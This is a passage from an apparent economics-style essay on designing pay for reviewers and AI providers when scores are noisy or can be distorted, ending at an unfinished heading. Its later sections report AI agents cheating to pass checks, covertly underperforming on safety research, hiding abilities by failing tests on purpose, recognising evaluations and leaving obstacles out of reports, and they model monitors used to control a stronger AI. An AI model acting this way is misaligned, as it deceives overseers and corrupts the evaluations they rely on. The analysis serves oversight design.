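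Other parts of the noise also vary with the task, the system being tested and the judge. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge in Zhu and colleagues' MT-Bench study but one of the harshest on conversations about mental health. The variance from the choice of question was 1.53 for the weakest system and 0.39 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Ayyagari replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 as the judge, repeat verdicts disagreed less often on Arena-Hard (3.6%, down from 5.2%), but a similar measure of instability on MT-Bench rose from 12% to 15%. Wang's rule for tests with an answer key carries over to new settings far better, because the variance follows from the accuracy.

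For judged work, a trial in which one provider works at several known levels of effort, such as different computing budgets, would settle the matter. Several judges would grade each answer more than once, and people would check a random sample at every effort level. The studies above mostly compare different models, so they don't show how one provider's average score rises with its effort. The employer would also have to repeat the trial after the provider or the judge changed models, to see how long the estimates last.

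The human checks would be the expensive part. If the judge is right about 70% of the time on both correct and wrong answers, J is 0.4, and estimating it to within 0.1 takes about 160 answers of each kind. Even then, the right rate for a $1 incentive could be anywhere from $2 to $3.33 a point. If a system errs 1% of the time, people would have to check about 16,000 randomly chosen answers to find 160 wrong ones. Planting errors could be cheaper, but planted errors can replace real ones only if the judge catches both at the same rate.

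## What happens when the measured party can distort the score

The studies of evaluation noise mostly measured systems that had nothing to gain from a higher score. Once pay depends on the score, a provider has a reason to look for ways to raise it without improving the work, and the employer's earlier estimates of the noise may no longer apply. More data on past scores won't fix this, because the provider chooses part of the error after seeing the contract. One response is to model uncertainty about what the provider can do instead of uncertainty about random error.

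### A guarantee from one known action

In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) studies a principal who knows some of the agent's possible actions and fears there are others. Each action has a cost to the agent and a probability distribution over outputs. The agent knows all its options and picks the one with the highest expected pay after costs. Both sides are risk-neutral, and pay can't fall below zero. The principal may know the average output of only one action, whereas in the noise-only theorems she knew the average result of every level of effort.

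Suppose a buyer knows one way for a provider to do a job. It produces output worth Y on average and costs the provider c. She offers the provider a share α of the output. The provider can earn αY − c by using the known method, so it will switch to another method only if that earns at least as much. Its expected pay is therefore at least αY − c whatever it does. The buyer keeps (1 − α)/α dollars for every dollar she pays, so her expected profit is at least

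((1 − α)/α)(αY − c) = Y + c − αY − c/α.

The best share is α = √(c/Y), which gives a guarantee of

(√Y − √c)².

If Y is 100 and c is 25, the best share is 0.5 and the guarantee is 25, a third of the known method's surplus of 75. In the worst case, the provider also has a free method that produces just over 50. The provider would earn 25 from the known method and slightly more from the free one, so it switches, and the buyer keeps about 25. With a share of 0.8, the provider would switch only if the free method produced more than about 69, but the buyer would then keep only a fifth of that, or about 14.

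A bonus can do much worse. Suppose the known method produces 50 or 150 with equal odds, 150 is the most that any method can produce, and the buyer pays 100 for an output of 150 and nothing otherwise. The provider still earns 25 after costs from the known method, but would earn the same from a free method that produces 150 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. The free method leaves the buyer with only 12.50. No bonus paid only for an output of 150 guarantees her more than about 13.40.

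Carroll proves that no contract beats the best linear one by drawing a straight line through each contract's worst case. For this bonus, the line pays two thirds of output, from nothing at zero output to 100 at an output of 150. It never pays less than the bonus, and it also pays for an output of 50. This makes the known method more attractive relative to the shortcut and raises the guarantee to 20.80. Every contract has such a line that guarantees at least as much, and choosing the best share raises the guarantee to 25.

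The result holds even if the buyer fears just one hidden action, as long as that action could be anything and not only a variation on the known ones. Offering a menu of contracts doesn't raise the guarantee. The result does depend on limited liability, because a provider that could bear losses would pay the buyer the whole surplus of 75 up front.

The model also assumes that no action gives the agent a private benefit. If an unknown action might bring the provider a benefit worth up to 24, such as from using the buyer's data for its own purposes, the calculation is the same as if the known method cost 49 instead of 25. The best share rises to 0.7 and the guaranteed profit falls to 9. If the possible benefit is 75 or more, no contract guarantees any profit.

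### Drawing the share at random

Carroll left open whether the principal could do better by choosing a contract at random. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, show that she usually can, and that she needs to randomise only over linear contracts.

Suppose the buyer offers a share of 0.25 with probability 0.4 and a share of 0.5 with probability 0.6. The provider sees the share before it chooses a method. Let e₁ be the output it chooses at the lower share and e₂ the output at the higher one. The provider passes up e₂ at the lower share, so producing e₂ must cost it at least (e₂ − e₁)/4 more than producing e₁. At the higher share, it must still earn at least the 25 that the known method offers. Together these conditions imply that e₁ + e₂ is at least 100. The buyer's expected profit is

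0.4 × 0.75e₁ + 0.6 × 0.5e₂ = 0.3(e₁ + e₂),

so she is sure of 30, compared with 25 from a fixed share. The free method that produces 50 is the worst case for a share of 0.5, but it leaves her with 37.50 when the share is 0.25.

The best lottery draws the provider's share from a continuous range, here 0 to about 0.62, and guarantees about 38.20. The provider gets more than half of the output 28% of the time, but about 30% of the time its share is below 0.25, too low to cover the cost of the known method. The buyer doesn't need to commit to the lottery, because against the worst set of actions she earns the same from every share in the range.

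The lottery improves the guarantee only if the provider's options are fixed before the draw. If the provider can develop a shortcut to suit the share it receives, the guarantee returns to 25. A lottery therefore seems better suited to a single job than to a long contract with a provider that keeps updating its models.

### When the score is only a proxy

These guarantees require the buyer to base payment on the output she values. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* makes the same assumption and derives a similar formula from diminishing returns rather than a worst-case analysis. If accuracy rises towards a ceiling as the provider spends more tokens, the best share for a single model is the square root of the lowest share at which the provider will spend any tokens. In the example above, the known method becomes worthwhile at a share of 0.25, whose square root is 0.5.

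Suppose instead that the buyer pays half of a score that normally equals the value of the output. There might be an action, unknown to the buyer, that costs the provider nothing, scores 100 and produces nothing of value. The provider would earn 50 from it instead of 25 from honest work, and the buyer would lose 50. If actions like this may exist for any score, every contract that pays anything can lose the buyer money, and the highest profit the buyer can guarantee is zero, by paying nothing.

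The argument still partly holds if the buyer can limit how far the score departs from the output's true value. If the score can exceed that value by at most 10, her profit falls by at most 10 at any share. A share of 0.5 is still best and guarantees her a profit of 15. If the score can be as much as twice the true value, a share of 0.5 guarantees her no profit. The best share is then about 0.35, which guarantees 4.30. A buyer who suspects proportional inflation should therefore offer a smaller share.

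Extra measurements can help if they reveal something about what the agent's action must have cost, as a reliable log of computing time might. Carroll shows that the best contract then pays a constant rate on each measurement in addition to the share of output. But output must still be measured, so a log of computing time can't replace it.

Distortion can also be partial. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an AI agent that divides a firm's computing capacity between useful work and a task that raises a proxy score. The agent cares about both the firm's profit and the score, while the owner cares only about profit and can't control how the agent uses the capacity. The agent diverts b units until one more would cost as much in profit as it adds in score:

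marginal profit = ψ/(b₀ + b),

where ψ measures how much the agent cares about the score, and b₀ affects how quickly diversion runs into diminishing returns. If ψ is 30, b₀ is 5 and each unit of useful computing adds 2 to profit, the agent diverts 10 units. If useful computing adds 4, it diverts only 2.5. The size of the error therefore depends on business conditions, so an employer who measured it in a good year could underestimate it in a bad one.

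### Abilities that agents can hide but not fake

A provider may also distort a score downwards. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study AI agents whose abilities and aims are both unknown. They assume that an agent can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging, but can't fake an ability it lacks. The designer announces in advance how test results will affect rewards or permissions, so a system may have a reason to fail.

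Whether testing helps depends on how ability and aims are related. Suppose an AI agent orders stock for a warehouse. The right order is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100 units. The agent knows the right amount but prefers to exceed it by a fixed number of units, and the designer can only cap the order. If the loss is the square of the error, the best cap is 90 units for an agent that wants 10 too many and 60 for one that wants 40 too many.

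Suppose there are two systems, a weaker one that can handle orders of up to 90 units and a stronger one that can handle any order. If the stronger system wants 10 units too many and the weaker one 40, the designer can give a cap of 90 to whichever passes a hard test. The weaker system would like that cap too but can't pass, so testing works as well as knowing each system's aims. If instead the stronger system wants 40 too many and the weaker one 10, the stronger system can fail the test on purpose to get the looser cap meant for the weaker one. The test is then useless, and the designer can do no better than a single cap, which is about 71 if the two systems are equally common.

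Bergemann and colleagues prove that, for a continuous range of abilities, testing achieves everything that full information would if bias falls as ability rises, and nothing if bias rises with ability. In mixed cases, the best rule may set a common cap for systems of middling ability and relax it for those that demonstrate high ability. Likewise, a pay rule that ever offers better terms for a lower score gives the measured party a reason to fail deliberately, so a low score is weaker evidence about ability than a high one.

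### A monitor with its own bias

Developers increasingly use a weaker, better-understood AI system to supervise a stronger one. In another example from Bergemann and colleagues, the monitor observes exactly how biased the stronger system is but is also biased itself. The designer can let the monitor approve or block the stronger system, choose which actions to permit, or set its rewards.

Giving the monitor more power doesn't always help. Suppose the monitor is biased toward ordering 10 units too many, and the stronger system is either unbiased or biased toward ordering 30 too many. If the monitor sets the rewards, it can fully control the stronger system, so every order is 10 units too high. By Bergemann and colleagues' formulas, the designer should let the monitor only approve or block orders if the stronger system is biased less than about 9% of the time, and let it set rewards if the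 stronger system is biased more than about 12% of the time. Between those thresholds, it is best to let the monitor choose which orders are permitted.

The designer can remove the monitor's influence with a menu of rewards, even without knowing the monitor's bias, as long as the size of that bias has a known limit. The monitor chooses an item from the menu, and each item exactly cancels one possible bias in the stronger system. Each item also permits two extreme orders, one far too high and one far too low. Under these rewards, the stronger system chooses an extreme order only if the monitor picked the wrong item.

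For example, suppose the monitor's bias is at most 10 units and the extremes are an order of 160 and a return of 60. A monitor that wants orders to be 10 units too high could pick an item that leaves that much bias uncorrected, and it would get the order it wants on most days. But on the one day in ten when the right order is above 90, the stronger system would order 160. The monitor's expected loss would be about three times its loss from choosing honestly, so it chooses honestly, and the stronger system orders the right amount.

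The construction assumes that rewards cost the designer nothing and have no upper limit, and that the designer can effectively forbid any other order with an unlimited penalty. These assumptions may be reasonable for rewards in a training run, but not for payments to a person or a company. The monitor must also know the stronger system's bias exactly and dislike extreme errors as much as it does in the model. The rewards depend on the actual order, so the designer must measure it correctly. If the stronger system can falsify the record of its orders, the menu no longer controls what it does.

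### Evidence that AI systems distort scores

AI systems distort scores in practice. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan published results on how often AI agents cheat, meaning that they pass a check without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives cheating rates across 25 scenarios of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan funds its public evaluations itself. It has developed other tests with Nvidia, but Nvidia's models were among those that cheated most often.

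These rates come from Gray Swan's test scenarios, so they don't measure how often an agent would cheat on ordinary jobs. But they do show that the error in a score can depend heavily on which system is being tested. Even the lowest rate matters if chances to cheat are common, because an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities.

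Other evaluators have found the same behaviour. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes cybersecurity tests in which the institute, UK AISI, had not prompted any model to cheat. UK AISI treats its measured rates of cheating as lower bounds, because the AI monitor that reviewed the models' work may have missed some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, found successful cheating in records of earlier evaluations and warns that its review may also have missed some.

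The results on testing assume that agents can't fake ability, but a system that passes a hard test by cheating looks stronger than it is. The results therefore apply only to tests that resist cheating. A low measured rate may also understate the true rate. In safety documentation quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It might therefore behave better in a test than at work.

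OpenAI has also found distortion in the other direction, reporting in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did less than it could on safety research without saying so. According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model completed about 10% of the hidden grading items on matched coding tasks when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when described as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment in most of the sessions where researchers first noticed it.

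According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI found no sign of strategic sandbagging, in which the model would hide its abilities to influence decisions about its deployment. The gap shrank from 6 percentage points to 0.75 when researchers excluded all cases in which the model's reasoning showed even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, though it can't rule out motives that don't appear in the model's written reasoning.

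The error is a problem for an employer whatever the motive. If she estimated the model's average performance on capabilities research, she would expect 16% on safety research and get 10%, and she would never discover the difference by repeating the first measurement. Training may have contributed to the gap, which grew from almost nothing during reinforcement learning. In certain tests, one of the graders used in training rated covert underperformance above open refusal and complete work. IT之家 notes that OpenAI couldn't establish whether this grader caused the problem, but a reward with that flaw reinforces the behaviour the designer wants to prevent.

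### What would show that a score is safe to pay on

A buyer needs evidence of how far the score can depart from the real value of the work when somebody is trying to distort it. She could pay a skilled team to raise the score as far as possible without improving the work, then have experts examine the results. If the team can't inflate the score by more than 10 points, she has some basis for the guarantee of 15 in the earlier example. This test can show that a given distortion is possible but can't rule out a larger one, because a provider with more time or better models might find a method the team missed.

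She should also thoroughly check a random sample of the provider's paid work, without letting the provider know which jobs she will check. If 300 checks find no faked work, she can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the work is faked. If her checks catch only half of the fakes, that limit rises to about 2%. She can estimate the catch rate by including known examples of cheating, as UK AISI did with its monitor. She can similarly test paid human reviewers by planting errors in the work they review.

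She has to run the checks at the rate of pay she intends to use, because a larger reward gives the provider more reason to distort the score. She could raise the rate for a randomly chosen half of the jobs and compare the change in the score with the change in the experts' assessment. If the score rises by 10 points but the assessed quality rises by only 4, she is paying for 6 points of distortion.

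Low scores need a different test, in which the buyer can offer a reward for doing well, or describe the same task in several ways, and see whether performance changes. OpenAI's matched tasks revealed a performance gap that its monitors mostly missed. The buyer would have to repeat all these checks whenever the provider changes its model. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol performed about equally well on both kinds of research, so testing it would have given no warning about GPT-6 Astra.

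## How much worst-case pay design gives up

A common objection to worst-case pay design is that it is too cautious, because the employer pays for protection against bad noise even when the noise is mild. How much she loses depends on the possibilities she guards against, the true noise and the alternative she would have chosen.

### An uncertain variance

With linear pay, normal noise, and the cost and risk parameters set to 1, total surplus at slope β is β − β²(1 + σ²)/2. If the employer knows only that the variance σ² lies between 0.5 and 4, the worst case is a variance of 4, because more variance always lowers the surplus. The worst-case slope is therefore the best slope for that variance.

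| Slope | How the employer chooses it | Surplus if σ² = 0.5 | Surplus if σ² = 4 | Regret if σ² = 0.5 | Regret if σ² = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Worst case | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.31 | Average at even odds | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.37 | Minimax regret | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.67 | Best for σ² = 0.5 | 0.33 | −0.44 | 0 | 0.54 |

If the variance is 0.5, the worst-case slope gives up almost half of the attainable surplus. But the slope that is best for a variance of 0.5 yields a surplus of −0.44 if the variance is 4. An employer choosing between these two slopes should take the higher one only if she is at least 77% sure that the variance is 0.5. At even odds, the worst-case slope yields 0.135 on average and a slope of 0.31 yields 0.154, so the worst-case slope gives up about 12%.

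In this model, an employer who plans for a variance of H when the true variance is L gives up a share

((H − L)/(1 + H))²

of the attainable surplus. With L at 0.5, the share is 49% if H is 4 but only 6% if H is 1.

The employer may not collect all of the surplus in the table. If she must set the fixed payment before she learns the variance, and wants to be sure the reviewer accepts, she has to compensate the reviewer for the risk at a variance of 4. With a slope of 0.20, she then keeps 0.10 whatever the variance. The reviewer gets the other 0.07 when the variance is low.

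Some worst-case criteria are less severe. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks contracts by the smallest share of the principal's full-information earnings that they secure. Applied to total surplus in this example, this criterion selects the slope of 0.31, which secures 71% of the attainable surplus at either end of the range. The slope of 0.20 secures only 51%.

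### An uncertain shape or range

In Carroll and Meng's model, the worst-case contract guarantees the employer 0.32 under every distribution of shocks that averages zero and never falls below −0.2. If the shocks were spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2, an employer who knew this would ask for an effort of 0.8 + ε after a shock of ε. By Carroll and Meng's formula for a known distribution, she would earn 0.327 on average, so the worst-case contract would give up 2%. If there were no noise, an employer who knew that could earn 0.50, and the worst-case contract would give up 36%.

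Knowing the range of the shocks is worth much more here than knowing the shape of their distribution. Suppose the shocks are spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05. An employer who knows only that they never fall below −0.05 can guarantee 0.451, and one who knows the whole distribution can earn 0.452. An employer who still plans for shocks as low as −0.2 earns 0.32, so almost all of her loss comes from using too wide a range.

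Assuming too narrow a range of shocks can cost the employer more than assuming too wide a range. If she assumes a limit of −0.05 and the shocks are +0.2 or −0.2 with equal odds, the agent stops working after every bad shock. The employer's average profit is 0.13 instead of the 0.32 she would have earned with the cautious contract. This mistake costs her 0.19, compared with 0.13 for planning for −0.2 when the limit is −0.05.

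A very wide set can leave no useful guarantee. In the model of *False Positives and Innovation Incentives*, an engineer decides whether to test a new feature, and the firm launches it if its result in a noisy experiment passes a threshold. At a common threshold, a feature with no effect passes 2.5% of the time, so a $2,000 launch bonus is worth $50 on average to an engineer who knows his feature is useless. The firm can combine the bonus with a share of the feature's long-run value, but it can recover only a limited amount from him if the feature does harm.

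Suppose the firm knows only that the feature's average quality is finite and that its quality is nonnegative with at least some given probability. Then no contract of this kind guarantees the firm any positive share of its full-information profit. Such a guarantee would require the engineer to run every experiment worth its cost and no others, whatever he privately knows. The firm can get a positive guarantee if it seeks one only on experiments whose expected surplus exceeds a sufficiently high threshold, and seeks only to avoid losing money on the rest.

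### When averaging is more cautious

Designing for the average can also lead to weaker incentives than designing for the worst case. Suppose the employer and the reviewer both describe their uncertainty about the variance with an inverse-gamma distribution, a common choice in Bayesian statistics because it simplifies the calculations. Averaging normal noise over this distribution gives Student-t noise, which produces extreme scores far more often than normal noise does.

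With exponential utility and a known variance, the noise in linear pay multiplies the reviewer's expected disutility by

exp(r²β²σ²/2).

The inverse-gamma distribution gives some weight to arbitrarily large variances, and this factor grows faster than the weights shrink, so the factor's average is infinite for any slope other than zero. No fixed payment would persuade the reviewer to accept even a tiny linear incentive, so the best slope is zero. A worst-case designer who caps the variance at 4 would choose a slope of 0.20.

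The result depends on the reviewer sharing the employer's uncertainty. If the reviewer knows the variance but the employer does not, the employer can average the surplus over the possible variances. With a mean variance of 2.25, she chooses a slope of 0.31, as she did at even odds.

The two designers also allow for different variances. If both sides are certain that the variance never exceeds 4, a designer who averages never sets a slope below 0.20. With even odds on variances of 0.5 and 4, and a reviewer who shares the uncertainty, the slope is about 0.30. A worst-case designer who allowed for any variance would choose a slope of zero too. Real scores have upper and lower limits, so the penalty can't actually be infinite. But an employer who chooses a prior for convenience may still set weak incentives because of extreme scores she has never observed.

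### How far linear pay can fall short

Worst-case design often leads to linear pay, so how much it gives up also depends on how well linear pay does when the noise is not at its worst. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* gives an example in which an agent can produce 1 for free or 3 at a cost of 4/3. The optimal contract pays 4/3 for an output of 3 and nothing for an output of 1, leaving the principal 5/3. A linear contract must pay two thirds of output to make producing 3 worthwhile for the agent, which leaves the principal only 1. She loses the difference by paying for the first unit, which the agent would produce anyway. Paying two thirds of output above 1 would bring her back to 5/3.

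If the agent has n possible actions, the optimal contract earns at most n times as much as the best linear one. The worst ratio also grows only with the logarithm of the range of average outcomes, or of the range of costs. Linear pay can therefore be very far from optimal only if the agent has many actions that differ enormously in both average outcomes and cost. These limits hold even when linear pay is compared with the total surplus attainable if effort were visible. The number of possible scores does not limit the ratio, which can be arbitrarily large with three or more scores.

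With two levels of effort, the best linear contract earns the employer at least half as much as the optimal contract, but this ratio includes the value the employer gets without offering any incentive. Suppose each point of quality is worth $10 to the employer of the reviewer who averages 80 with care and 70 without, and the noise never exceeds 4 points. The $30 bonus for careful work then leaves the employer $770. Linear pay at $3 a point leaves $560, so the best linear contract pays nothing and leaves $700. That is 91% of the optimum, even though the reviewer skims every batch.

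Economists have found smaller losses in more specific settings. In *On the Performance of Linear Contracts*, Bose, Pal and Sappington (2011) study a risk-averse agent with limited wealth and a principal who knows the noise. In a broad class of cases, linear pay gives the principal at least 95% of the optimal profit, provided the agent's effort is productive enough. Their earlier paper, *On the Design and Performance of Piece-Rate Contracts* (2009), found that piece rates can perform relatively poorly when effort is very productive. A piece rate, as usually defined, has no separate fixed payment, which may explain the difference.

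Uncertainty about the agent can improve the relative performance of linear pay. Alon, Dütting and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty*, consider a principal who knows the score distributions but has only a prior over how costly effort is to the agent. An agent with cost αc who receives a share α of output works at least as hard as an agent with cost c who keeps all of it. The principal's profit from low-cost agents therefore makes up for much of the surplus she does not get from high-cost ones.

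For example, suppose higher costs are never more likely than lower ones, and agents with costs up to three times the minimum account for at most a third of the attainable surplus. Some linear contract earns at least a ninth of that surplus, however many actions the agent has. If costs can be arbitrarily close to zero, the guaranteed fraction rises to a quarter. Alon and colleagues warn against taking these constants literally. They emphasise that, under such assumptions, the loss from using a linear contract does not grow with the number of actions, as it can for contracts that pay nothing until output passes a threshold.

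The theorem guarantees little when nearly all of the surplus comes from the lowest-cost agents. In one of the paper's examples, costs are spread evenly between 1 and 100, but agents with costs below 2 account for at least 99.8% of the attainable surplus. The principal then almost knows the cost of any agent worth hiring, so linear pay loses the advantage it had under uncertainty.

### The price of not knowing a provider's costs

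*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) studies how to pay for AI services when the provider's costs are unknown. A company wants a provider to use its best language model, but the provider could secretly use a cheaper one. The company knows how each model's output scores. It doesn't know what the models cost to run, only that the best one costs at most b more than any alternative.

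The cheapest contracts that work for all such costs are statistical tests with a payment for passing. If the best model passes with probability p and the only alternative passes with probability q, the payment must be at least b/(p − q), and the provider expects

bp/(p − q).

The reviewer's earlier pass/fail bonus, which paid $90 on average for care that cost her $30, follows the same formula. If there are several cheaper models, the company needs a test that works against all of them. The test that minimises the largest payment may differ from the one that minimises expected pay.

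If the extra cost is between a and b, robust pay costs at most b/a times as much as pay designed with known costs. For example, an employer who knows only that care costs the reviewer between $20 and $30 would spend $90 when $60 might have been enough. But the company in this model knows the score distributions, so the extra pay protects it against unknown costs, not unknown noise.

### How to size the ambiguity set

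An employer can use past scores to decide which kinds of noise to guard against. If the noise is normal and the scores are independent, the usual 95% confidence interval for the variance has an upper limit of

(n − 1)s²/χ²,

where n is the number of scores, s² is their sample variance, and χ² is the 2.5th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The table shows what happens if the employer plans for this upper limit. It assumes that the true variance is 1, so the best slope is 0.5, and that the sample variance happens to be 1 too.

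| Number of scores | Upper limit on the variance | Worst-case slope | Surplus given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.5 | 0.02 | 90% |
| 10 | 3.33 | 0.23 | 29% |
| 30 | 1.81 | 0.36 | 8% |
| 100 | 1.35 | 0.43 | 2% |

Worst-case design leaves almost no incentive when the employer has three scores, but with thirty she gives up 8% of the attainable surplus. The objection that worst-case design is too cautious is therefore strongest when she has little data, although that is also when she has the least basis for choosing any other design.

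The employer also chooses the confidence level. A 95% interval misses the true variance one time in twenty, so planning for its upper limit doesn't give a guarantee. An employer who can absorb an occasional loss might use an 80% interval instead. With ten scores, this lowers the upper limit to 2.16 and the lost surplus to about 13%.

These intervals are too narrow if the scores leave out a source of noise, such as differences between judges. In Messing's applications, the true variance was at least 4.5 times the estimate. If an employer with 100 scores multiplies the upper limit by 4.5, she gives up 51% of the surplus when the true variance is 1. If she doesn't, and the true variance is 4.5, her slope of 0.43 produces a loss of 0.07. Hiring more judges would help her learn which case she is in.

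Under the mean-only design, the relevant uncertainty is how much care raises the average score. Suppose the employer scores 100 careful batches and 100 skimmed ones, with a standard deviation of 7 points in each group. If the averages differ by 10 points, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 12. To be confident that the reviewer will take care, the employer must set pay using the lower limit of 8, which means paying $3.75 a point instead of $3. This raises the expected cost of a careful batch from $240 to $300. With 400 batches of each kind, the lower limit is about 9 points and the expected cost falls to $267.

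Data can show that shocks beyond a given limit are rare, though they can never rule them out. If 300 past shocks all stayed above −0.2, the employer can be 95% confident that the chance of a worse one is below about 1%. Under Carroll and Meng's contract, the agent stops working after such a shock, which costs the employer about 0.48 if the shock is only slightly beyond the limit. A 1% chance of this lowers her average profit from 0.32 to about 0.315. The contract's fragility is therefore a serious problem only if shocks beyond the limit are common or very large.

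### Comparing the designs on real workers

DellaVigna and Pope ran an experiment on how people respond to different contracts. Online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes and earned a point for each pair of keystrokes. The researchers randomly assigned roughly 550 workers to each of seven pay schemes. One scheme had no performance pay, four paid piece rates, and two paid a bonus for reaching 2,000 points. Average scores ranged from 1,521 without performance pay to 2,188 with the larger bonus.

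*A/B Contracts* (Georgiadis and Powell, 2022) uses these data to test a model-based way of improving pay. The employer compares results under two contracts to estimate how effort changes the distribution of scores and how strongly workers respond to incentives. She then uses a standard model of hidden effort to calculate a better contract. On average, the new contract achieves about 68% of the possible profit gain over an existing contract. In a second experiment, on data entry, it achieves about 75%.

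*Robust Contracts* (Antic and Georgiadis, 2022) applies a worst-case criterion to the same seven schemes. The employer knows how workers responded to the contracts already tried, but not what their effort costs or what else they might do. For each of the 127 possible selections of known schemes, Antic and Georgiadis look for the contract with the highest guaranteed profit. It is always the most profitable scheme already in the selection, so an employer who uses this criterion never adopts a new design.

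Suppose an employer knows the results of only one contract, which produces output worth 100 for average pay of 60 and leaves her 40. If she offers less for the same work, the workers' costs may be just high enough that they stop, and if she offers more, they may do what they did before, so she can't be sure of gaining from either change. Knowing an upper limit on the workers' costs can let her guarantee herself more. If she learns that the work costs them at most 4, she can offer them a fifth of output and guarantee herself 64. If she knows only that it costs them at most 25, the best linear contract guarantees her just 25, so she should keep the contract she has.

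*Robust Contracts* assumes that the employer knows the exact score distribution under each tested contract. Antic and Georgiadis conjecture that allowing for sampling error would make a new contract more likely to have a higher guarantee, whereas allowing for hidden differences between workers would favour the existing contracts. *Data Driven Contract Design* (Burkett and Rosenthal, 2024) studies essentially the same problem and shows that the optimal contract either is one already tested or combines tested contracts with a share of the employer's profit, so some data can justify a new contract.

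The contrast between these results suggests that worst-case design can give up large gains. But Georgiadis and Powell measured the gains with a benchmark model fitted to the same experiment, and they didn't try the redesigned contracts on workers. The benchmark also shares some of their method's assumptions, which probably favors the method. The worst-case employer was guarding against unknown costs and actions, not unknown noise in the score.

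Past changes in pay can provide similar evidence. D'Haultfœuille and Février (2020), in *The provision of wage incentives*, studied interviewers for France's national statistics institute, whose piece rate rose from 20.2 to 22.9 euros in 2003. They used the change to estimate a model of the interviewers' behaviour and examine whether simple linear pay was close to optimal. An annotation company could do the same with its own records, but the answer would still depend on the model it fitted.

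An employer could directly test how much worst-case pay design gives up by randomly assigning reviewers or AI providers to one of three contracts computed from the same pilot data. These would be the contract that is best on average, the worst-case contract for a 95% ambiguity set, and the minimax-regret contract. Experts would secretly check a sample of the work, so that errors in the score that determines pay wouldn't affect the measure of quality. The employer would then compare the value of the work, minus pay, across the groups.

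The trial would have to cover many types of task and several judges. Worst-case pay is most useful when the noise is worse than the pilot suggested, and such noise might never appear in a trial on one well-understood task. The employer should therefore compare profits on the worst tenth of tasks as well as average profits. If the employer earned less on average with worst-case pay and no more on the worst tasks, worst-case pay would be too cautious for that kind of work.

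In *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025) show that companies can run experiments of this kind. They randomly assigned 294 car dealerships to receive sales bonuses either afterwards or in advance, with advance bonuses to be returned if the dealership missed its targets. They found strong signs that paying in advance did harm, but their estimates were somewhat imprecise even with that many dealerships. If profit per reviewer has a standard deviation of 30% of its mean, a trial with the usual 80% power needs about 35 reviewers per contract to detect a 20% difference in profit, and about 560 to detect a 5% one.

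## Whether evaluators respond to pay as the models assume

All the designs so far assume that agents weigh their effort against what it adds to their expected pay. If they don't, the choice between pay designed for the worst case and pay designed for a known distribution matters less, because neither will produce the effort its theory predicts. Experiments with crowdworkers, recruiters and pollution auditors only partly support the assumption. People respond to pay, but based on the contract they think they have, and some collect a bonus without doing the work it was meant to encourage.

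### When effort improves the work

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues paid 1,000 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers $0.50 each to proofread an article containing 20 planted typos. Some workers could earn another $1 by finding 75% of the typos that other workers found. Those workers found 1.3 more typos on average than workers offered no bonus.

An unconditional extra dollar had the same effect, although in the standard model a fixed payment doesn't change effort. The researchers suggest that workers fear having careless work rejected, so higher pay gives them more to lose. When the researchers guaranteed payment to anyone who found at least one typo, workers without a performance bonus found 1.3 to 1.5 fewer typos. The performance bonus was still the cheaper way to improve quality, at about $0.36 per additional typo found, compared with $0.77 for the unconditional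 dollar.

Each extra dollar of bonus led people to find about 1.4 more typos, but a bonus of 5 cents had little or no effect. A worst-case design that sets a very weak incentive may therefore get even less effort than the formulas predict.

Workers also responded to what they believed about the target. The researchers asked one group to find at least 5 typos and another to find 25% of the typos that other workers found. With 20 typos in the article, the second target could never exceed 5, yet the second group found 1.9 more. They didn't know how many typos there were and may have thought they needed more. Ho and colleagues therefore propose a model in which a worker maximises

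p·Pr(base | q) + b·Pr(bonus | q) − c(q),

where p is the base payment, b the bonus and c(q) the cost of producing quality q. The probabilities are the worker's own beliefs, which may be wrong. Rosenthal's worst-case design addresses this kind of uncertainty, but the experiment didn't test linear pay against a bonus.

The bonus improved performance when workers looked for differences between pictures, but had no clear effect on 220 workers transcribing handwriting or 400 transcribing accented speech. The handwriting group already got 95% of the words right without a bonus. The speech group got only 75% right, but workers who spent longer did no better, so ability may have been the limit. If effort can't raise quality, the best incentive is zero, however noisy the measurements are. The researchers suggest running a pilot at flat pay to see whether quality rises with the time people spend. This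 would cost little, but slower workers might also be better for other reasons.

Each worker did one short task, and the researchers could count the planted typos exactly. The experiment therefore tests whether pay raises effort and whether effort raises quality, but it provides little evidence about how people respond when their pay depends on a noisy score.

### Reviewers with an AI assistant

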